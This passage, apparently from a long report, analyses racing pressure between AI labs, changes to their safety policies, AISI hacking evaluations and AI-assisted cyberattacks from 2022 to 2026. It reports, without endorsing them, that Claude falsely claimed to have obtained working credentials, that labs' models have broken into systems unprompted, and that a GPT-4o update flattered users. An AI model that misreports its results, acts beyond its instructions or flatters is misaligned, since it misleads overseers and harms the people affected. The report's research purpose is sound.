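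Most of the harm from a model that finds software flaws would fall on outsiders such as hospitals and their patients, while the developer may keep its revenue.

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how this affects the leader. Suppose a disaster costs each team only a share *h* of what it would otherwise have had. Winning with safety *s* is then worth 1 − *h*(1 − *s*), and losing to that winner is worth 1 − *e* times as much. By the same reasoning as before, the leader can afford a safety level of

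Δ/*e* − (1 − *h*)/*h*,

though never less than Δ, because at that level even a runner-up with no precautions can't overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.4, the original model gave a safety level of 0.5. If the teams bear 80% of the loss, it falls to 0.25. At 75% or less it is 0.2, the same as under complete enmity. So when outsiders bear enough of the harm, goodwill between the companies no longer makes the race safer. If the teams bear none of the loss, the leader has no selfish reason to take even those precautions.

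Han and colleagues' advice changes even more if a setback doesn't reduce the developer's earnings but costs outsiders ten times those earnings. When the prize is close, unsafe work then earns the developer more than safe work, however likely a setback is. But society loses from unsafe work once *p* exceeds about 3%, instead of 33%. Enforcing safety therefore helps at almost any level of risk, and developers never become safe voluntarily.

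Real developers bear some of the harm, because they run the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else, and because victims may sue or governments may intervene. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its own rules didn't require it, so a company may also care about outsiders or about its reputation with them. Landolt and colleagues' model of release timing assumes strong concern of this kind, because it counts the defenders' welfare as the lab's own payoff.

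A company without rivals would also test too little if testing costs money and the damage falls on others. Merging the competitors, as Armstrong and colleagues suggested, wouldn't solve that problem, and companies that cooperate could agree to test too little. A short testing period therefore doesn't by itself show that a company is racing. Better evidence would be shorter testing when a rival is about to launch.

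## Competition between AI companies and the time given to testing, 2022 to early 2026

Evidence of racing pressure could include shorter testing before a rival's launch, a launch date moved because of a rival, or a safety rule that loosens when rivals act. Faster releases alone are not evidence, because a company can also speed up by automating its tests, hiring more testers or changing little since the last model.

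Labs rarely publish their planned launch dates or the hours they spent on tests, so most of the evidence comes from employees who spoke to newspapers anonymously. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that developers trade safety for speed, but its only evidence is an essay and the resignations of safety researchers in 2024. Jan Leike, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he had led research on controlling future AI systems, and his complaint doesn't show how long anyone tested a particular model.

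### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks after managers told staff to get a chatbot ready. According to the New York Times, some executives feared that a rival would launch one before OpenAI finished its next large model, GPT-4. They also wanted to use people's reactions to improve GPT-4. So the launch that many people credit with starting the race was itself partly a response to a rival product that OpenAI only expected.

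Google had described LaMDA, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, in May 2021 but let few outsiders use it. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that wrong answers could damage the company's reputation and that it had to be more cautious than a small start-up. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In January the paper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. It also described a "green lane" to speed up Google's checks of AI products for fairness and other ethical problems. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

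In April, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who ran Google's reviews of AI risks, had overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch. The presentation and the green lane are good evidence that a rival's product changed Google's reviews, but they don't show which checks Google shortened or whether longer ones would have found more problems.

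The evidence that Microsoft cut testing is weaker. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", which suggests he enjoyed the competition but isn't evidence that he cut any tests. But a user in India had complained in November that a test version of Bing's chatbot was rude, and within ten days of its launch the chatbot had insulted users and told a reporter that it loved him. Microsoft said that very long conversations confused the model and that it needed the public's help to find such problems. It limited conversations to five questions.

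Rushing also cost Google money. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and on 8 February Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. In the game between companies A and B, such losses lower the reward for releasing first. But investors were reacting to a visible error and to doubts about Google's position in search, and they might not notice if a company skipped a test for dangerous abilities.

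### GPT-4o and the report of April 2025

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that the team testing for catastrophic risks had to fit its work into one week, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the results were in. A member of that team told the Post that a week had been enough but the timing had been "squeezed". An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google's conference and that testers had no time to double-check their work.

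Of all the episodes before 2026, this one has the best evidence that a company shortened its tests to meet a date chosen with a rival in mind. The two newspapers' accounts are consistent, and OpenAI defended the quality of the tests without disputing their length. The consequences are less clear. According to the Journal, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The system card rated that risk as just inside "medium", a level at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release. A longer test might therefore have changed the rating without stopping the launch. In June, OpenAI also postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content.

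In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time more generally, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers had been given several months for GPT-4 but now had days, and some had less than a week for the upcoming model, o3. The sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

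OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the newspaper's story, OpenAI published a new version of its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with automated tests designed for "a faster cadence of model deployment". The Decoder noted that the new rules came soon after the reports of shorter reviews.

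Under these rules every covered model takes the automated tests. If the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, wants more evidence, slower work can follow, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. If the automated scores stay below preset levels, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the need for faster tests to advances in reasoning that let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and doesn't mention rivals.

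Both explanations can be true, because a company under pressure has more reason to automate. Automation can replace weeks of repetitive work, but it helps less with finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI regards the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The comparison with GPT-4 also needs care, because the roughly seven months between the end of its training in August 2022 and its launch on 14 March 2023 were not spent only on testing. OpenAI also used much of that time to change how the model behaved. Microsoft then revealed that Bing's chatbot had been running on GPT-4 all along, so the public had started using a version of it five weeks before the launch.

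### Models released before their safety reports

Several companies have released models first and published the safety documents later.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | – |
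| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |

Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and that the first version was experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Late or missing safety reports keep outsiders from checking a model while people are already using it, but they are weak evidence of pressure to race. A company may finish its tests on time and write them up late, or it may test badly and still publish on launch day.

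### Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo and postponed work on advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but was bringing it forward to answer Google. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. According to the Wall Street Journal, some employees had asked for more time.

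Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, disputed the connection. She said GPT-5.2 had been in preparation for many months, and that the extra staff had helped but weren't the reason it came out that week. The memo shows that a rival's launch changed OpenAI's priorities, and the reports suggest that it also moved the release date. There is no comparable evidence that it affected testing. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, not necessarily to run more safety tests, and OpenAI published its safety results on the day of the launch.

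### How often the lead changes

The standard version of GPT-5.2 scored 153.75 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 tests, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.43. The gap of about 0.3 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles the index, counts 17 models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, compared with 352 days for GPT-4 before them.

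The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But Epoch counts models, so the total includes times when a company overtook its own earlier model. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro lost first place to GPT-5, which lost it two months later to GPT-5 Pro. By Epoch's scores, the last three models to take the lead before the end of June 2026 were also all from OpenAI.

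Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and some increases fall within the margin of error. Its guide to the index also warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests. Even so, several companies are plainly close together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it, so racing pressure could be strong when companies are this close.

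The count of launches can't show how those conditions affected testing, because it measures the time between launches, not the time from finishing a model to releasing it. A lab that launches a model every seven weeks could test each one for three days, or for 21 weeks if it has three in testing at once, and the count would be the same.

### OpenAI's rule about rivals

The influence of competition is easier to check in a company's written rules than in its launch dates. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

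OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability, including hacking, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model reaches High in hacking if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI warns that such a model "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance".

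If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" the release and judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve.

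Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with an attack and OpenAI's safeguards stop 900 of them. If all 900 can get the same help from a rival's model, the safeguards have prevented very little. But if OpenAI's model is better at the task, or the rival's is hard to obtain, lowering the safeguards would do real damage. OpenAI itself decides which case applies.

Requiring OpenAI's safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's is also a weak limit. If the rival's safeguards stop 20% of misuse, OpenAI's could fall from 90% to 21% and still meet this condition, so only OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk would prevent a large drop. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework had singled out this rule. OpenAI must announce any change it makes under the rule, so outsiders can see when this happens, and it announced none with its 2025 launches. The rule applies only to safeguards,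 so it neither permits nor forbids shorter tests.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

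Under the new version, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on what competitors are doing. The duty applies to models that Anthropic calls highly capable, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic makes no commitment in the case shown in the last row of the table.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
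| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Yes, until it matches their protections |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| The race is close and a competitor has weak protections | No |

The last row also describes the situation in which a company is most tempted to hurry. If the top models continue to replace one another every few weeks, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the policy did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview.

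Anthropic loosened the rule because of what it called a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

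Anthropic gave other reasons in a post explaining the change. Tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that doesn't prove they would help anyone make a weapon. Governments had acted slowly, and no single company could provide some of the protections Anthropic might need later. RAND had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible". These reasons would have mattered to Anthropic even without a close rival.

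People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the company let people believe it had bound itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on its promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between labs and with governments harder to reach.

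Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause if it wants to, and in the July version it promised to "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table doesn't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. The February change is therefore strong evidence that competition weakened a written commitment, but not that Anthropic tested any model for less time.

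### Models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two outside researchers had published their own copy. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so the case shows how a lab acted when it had little to lose by waiting.

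Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. Although it had a competitive product, it chose not to launch first and kept Claude for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, after rivals had launched their chatbots, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had become smaller.

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI said it spent months on the model before launch partly because competition might lower safety standards. It also asked expert forecasters how the launch might affect the speed of the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it down, but OpenAI did not wait that long.

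A later delay is harder to explain by weak competition. On 11 July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's new open-weight model because the company needed time for more safety tests and couldn't take the model back once people had downloaded it. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, the same day. OpenAI still waited until 5 August to release its own, though it could afford the delay because most of its income came from other models.

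Companies also make testing mistakes that have no obvious connection with a rival. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but other tests and a trial with users had looked good, and OpenAI released it. More testing time would not have helped if managers gave too little weight to what the testers had already found.

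### Competition for safety

Competition might also raise standards, if companies copy each other's precautions or fear looking less careful than a rival. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind about eight. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. Employees at rival companies also publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and xAI published one the next month.

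However, a framework doesn't guarantee longer tests. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

Governments also pushed for safety frameworks, so they share the credit with the labs. Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

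## Measuring AI in attack and defence, 2023 to 2026

A lab that promises to add safeguards once its model becomes dangerous at hacking needs a way to measure how well the model hacks. Testers give models isolated exercises and simulated networks to break into. They also measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time human experts need for it. Far fewer tests measure how well AI repairs software or catches intruders.

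### Exercises and simulated networks

In an isolated exercise, known as capture-the-flag, the tester hides a piece of text on a small system with a known weakness. The model must find and use the weakness to retrieve the text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its exercises by the experience a person would need. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level exercises in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, AISI found.

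OpenAI's scores on such exercises rose even faster, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. But each exercise tests one skill on a target known to have a weakness. A real intruder has to link dozens of steps across several machines, often without knowing whether there is a way in.

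AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full takeover takes 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them, although its researchers put the figure at 14 in an earlier paper. Each model in the table had ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes).

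| Model | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |

The last two results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference. If two equally good models had nine successes in total, their counts would differ by three or more over a third of the time. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had released nothing new between the earlier version and this one, so a model can become more capable without a launch that outsiders could count.

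In a long test, a small improvement at each step can also greatly increase how often a model finishes. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and the model can't retry a step. It has to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish a 32-step attack 30% of the time, and at just over 98% to finish it 60% of the time.

These networks had no security staff and lacked common protective software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty for the model. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

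The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It represents a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, management and research, and automated protection on its computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that nobody planted a way in, but the two OpenAI models found one in every run that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

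GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The median run for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

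AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not have obtained the same help. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, though they still had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other advantages for the attacker. No staff or defensive AI responded to the intrusion, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and the latest software fixes were missing. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

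Other conditions held the models back. They had no human partner, and AISI thinks a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve their results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the test that its successors passed every time, which is good evidence that skill rose sharply across one company's models. The results don't show much about how any of these models would do against a company whose staff were watching for attacks.

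### Task length and the computing budget

Once a model passes nearly every exercise, a better model can't score much higher. Researchers therefore estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. AISI, for example, expects Claude Sonnet 4.5 to succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The institute timed experts on over a third of its tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest.

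Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied the same method to 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found that the length of task at which models succeed half the time rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The growth per year in this table is calculated from the doubling times.

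| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, as estimated in February 2026, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

The two organisations used different tasks and different standards of success, so their doubling times of 5.7 and 4.7 months don't conflict. Leaving out any one model moves AISI's last estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of general software work. These results all show that progress sped up after 2024, though the exact rate is uncertain.

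Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than AISI's trend predicted, and the institute couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. The longest task in AISI's test takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A time horizon beyond the longest task is an extrapolation, so the test was no longer hard enough to measure how fast the best models were improving.

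All these figures also depend on how much computing the tester allows. Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex two million tokens per task and got a time horizon of 3.1 hours. With ten million, the model reached 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that improvement would take about ten months of progress. In AISI's earlier paper, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with ten million tokens and about 16 with 100 million.

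AISI limits its task-length tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. But attackers can use more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost less than $6. A doubling time measured on such a small budget can show how fast models improve but greatly underestimate what someone with a few hundred dollars could do.

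### Repair and detection

The largest public test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help on more than 54 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs. Between them, the systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). In the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%.

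The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and a task cost about $152. The final tested both finding and repairing the same flaws. Together, the systems repaired about four in five of the planted flaws they found, so finding flaws was harder than repairing them.

The percentages combine seven teams, though, and no single system did as well. DARPA's scoring could check that a patch fixed the planted flaw and that the program still passed its tests, but the program's maintainers may reject a patch that does both. The competition also didn't cover installation by users, and cutting repair time to 45 minutes makes little difference to an organisation that takes two months to install the patch.

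Google has tested its AI on software that people use. Big Sleep, a system from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, found a serious flaw in the database program SQLite in October 2024, before the faulty code had reached an official release. The programmers fixed it the same day. Google then failed to find the flaw by fuzzing for 150 hours of computing time. In July 2025 Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. In August it reported a first batch of 20 flaws in open-source programs. A human expert checked each report before Google sent it to the maintainers.

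These finds matter because the flaws were in real software, but they can't be turned into a success rate. Nobody knows how many flaws Big Sleep missed, and Google didn't say how many false reports its experts rejected. The same limit applies to CodeMender, Google DeepMind's code-repair system, which contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, and to the larger number of flaws that Anthropic's Glasswing partners found with Mythos Preview.

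A few researchers have tested attack and defence on the same programs. BountyBench, published in 2025 by a team led from Stanford University, tested whether AI systems could find flaws, exploit flaws that the testers had shown them, or repair those flaws. In up to three attempts, OpenAI's Codex program with the model o3 repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%, but found only 12.5% when it had to search for them itself. Other systems in the test were about as good at exploiting flaws as at repairing them, so the advantage depended partly on the software around the model. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026.

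The evidence on detecting intruders is thinner still. In Microsoft's randomised trial of its own product, Security Copilot, experienced analysts were 22% faster and 7% more accurate when they used it. The trial tested how well people answer questions about incidents that had already been noticed, not whether companies with the product suffer fewer break-ins.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes three ways defenders can use AI: to make systems harder to attack, to detect and investigate threats, and to limit the damage automatically. Public tests of AI mostly cover the first. One reason is that an attack has a clear goal, such as obtaining an administrator's password, and a computer can check whether the model has achieved it. A successful defence is harder to check because nothing unusual happens. To know that a defensive system prevented something, a tester needs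 a realistic attacker and a comparison with what would have happened without the system.

False alarms make detection even harder to score. Suppose a company records a million logins, of which ten belong to intruders. A detector that catches 99% of intruder logins and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which only about ten will be real. The detector's value then depends on whether anyone has time to look through the alarms. That differs from one company to the next, and an isolated test can't measure it.

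A test network with no real users also doesn't show the damage that Withers feared from automatic responses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has proposed AI systems that would find weaknesses and stop attacks across the country. Security companies discuss the plan in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. Futurescot reported that parts of the plan still require research, including AI that owners can trust to change their systems safely.

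The people who fund tests have also had more reason to measure attack than defence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to how well a model attacks, and no comparable rule makes a release depend on how well the model defends. Governments set up institutes such as AISI to warn them about threats. As a result, there are attack scores going back to 2023 but few comparable defence scores, and attack scores alone can't show that attackers are gaining on defenders.

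### Attacks by people using AI

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions sceptics' argument that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. That counts against the most alarming predictions, but the released GPT-5.5 had safeguards that the testers' version may have lacked, and most criminals can still earn money from easier methods.

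Records of real attacks are hard to interpret because victims see an intruder's actions but seldom the tools behind them. The company that runs the AI model can see how someone used it, but is then the only source of information about the misuse of its own product. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no outside company has any record. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent attacks that involve the big commercial models.

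In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money for not publishing it. On 13 November it reported that it had stopped an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic said Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each operation. A small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. China denied any involvement.

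Several security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies normally use to check such a report. The attackers had relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available tools. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. It reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

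Anthropic could see its customers' accounts, so its statement that somebody used Claude for intrusions is credible. Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed the attribution to China or the 80% to 90% figure. That figure is also a limited measure of Claude's role because it counts tasks, and an operation can consist mostly of routine work while its success depends on the few decisions that people make.

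Outsiders could check more of the evidence in the next large case. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking person or small group, apparently motivated by money, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. A firewall controls the traffic into a network. Amazon's investigators found the attackers' plans and notes on one of the attackers' servers, which was open to the internet. An independent security blog, Cyber and Ramen, also described files from that server.

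The attackers got in through exposed login pages with weak passwords and used no new flaw. They went deeper into several organisations, but their notes recorded repeated failures against up-to-date systems, and they usually gave up and looked for an easier victim. Amazon judged that they had little skill and that AI let them work on a scale that would once have needed a bigger team.

The same month, an Israeli security firm, Gambit Security, claimed that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Anthropic said it had investigated and closed the accounts involved, which supports the claim that someone misused the model. But the state of Jalisco denied a breach, and Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access. The size of the theft is therefore unconfirmed, and Gambit sells protection against such attacks.

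The British figures for the following months show no surge in serious incidents. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, supported 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A year earlier it had reported supporting 429 cases and rating 204 as nationally significant. If the centre counted the same way both years, the most serious attacks became rarer while AI models got much better at hacking. But these totals include all kinds of attackers and depend on what victims choose to report.

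The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Attackers connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools so that the models could plan a step, read the result and try again. Some victims lost services or had intruders in their systems. The NCSC said the weaknesses weren't new and the tools did nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't already do, but the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

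On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions, announced that some of its online services were down, and later confirmed an attack. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee three days later that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government hadn't named the tools or the attackers, and its investigation wasn't finished, but Engadget described the incident as "an AI-powered hack". Until investigators publish their findings, the claim that AI played a part is based on Burnham's statement.

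Everything investigators have described in these cases resembles older attacks that relied on late patches and weak passwords. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, made a similar point in November. He warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents caused by old weaknesses that attackers could now find on a huge scale, as The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reported. His agency thinks AI-powered ransomware is highly likely to hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. In all of these cases people were using AI, but companies' own models have also broken into systems without anyone telling them to.

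### The NCSC's warning of December 2026

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded the same day in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He called the result a significant step up and wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

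Haigh said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or give any evidence that a model could escape the notice of a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reported.

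That is an expert's judgement based on the poor security the NCSC often encounters, and Haigh didn't say how large the share might be. Testing it would mean letting a model attack a representative sample of real networks with their owners' permission. Zero Energy can't replace such a test because it is a single network that its designers deliberately made stronger than usual.

Haigh also expected open-weight models to reach comparable skill during 2027, since AISI's work suggests they trail the best models by four to six months. Lyptus estimated the lag at 5.7 months. Four to six months after GPT-6 Astra's release in September would be January to March 2027. The safeguards that AISI switched off for its test would then offer little protection, because people who run a model on their own computers can remove them.

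Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix flaws within hours instead of days. He admitted that none of the advice was new. An organisation that now takes two months to fix a flaw would have to work hundreds of times faster to do it within hours. Some old systems can't be patched, and Haigh recommended replacing those that can be reached from the internet or taking them offline. Until then, he said, their owners should assume that someone may already have broken in.

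## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and what defenders gained

From the spring of 2026, some organisations could use Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws and start repairing them early, while almost everyone else, including criminals, had to use weaker models. How much this helped depends more on how many flaws these organisations fixed before an attacker would have used them than on how many they found.

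### What Anthropic offered

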